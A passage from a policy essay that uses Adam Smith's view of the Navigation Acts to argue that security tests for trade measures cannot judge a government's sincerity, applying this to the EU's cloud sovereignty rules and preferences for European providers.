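Governments rarely act for a single reason, and a measure can be useful even if somebody profits from it. Adam Smith argued this in 1776 about England's Navigation Acts, which reserved much of the country's shipping for its own vessels. He thought the Acts were bad for trade and that hostility towards the Dutch had inspired some of their rules, but he considered them wise because England's defence depended on its sailors and ships.

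Smith's argument is right about motives, so the four tests should not be used to judge whether a government is sincere. A cynical government with good lawyers could pass them, and a sincere one could fail them by acting in a hurry. The tests can show whether the security reason would support the measure in its present form if nobody at home stood to gain. Often it would support only some parts of the measure. If no European company wanted the business, the third level of the EU's cloud rules would still make sense, provided that public bodies could run the service themselves, but the reciprocity conditions would not.

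The bonus points are a harder case. Their defenders can argue that a rule requiring European control is useless if no European company can run a ministry's cloud, so keeping such companies in business serves security. This concern is plausible, since EU providers' share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. But the same argument would justify supporting almost any domestic industry, including American steel. To limit it, the Commission would have to say how much capacity Europe needs and end the preference once Europe has it. It would also have to explain why a supplier in Britain or Japan couldn't provide some of that capacity.
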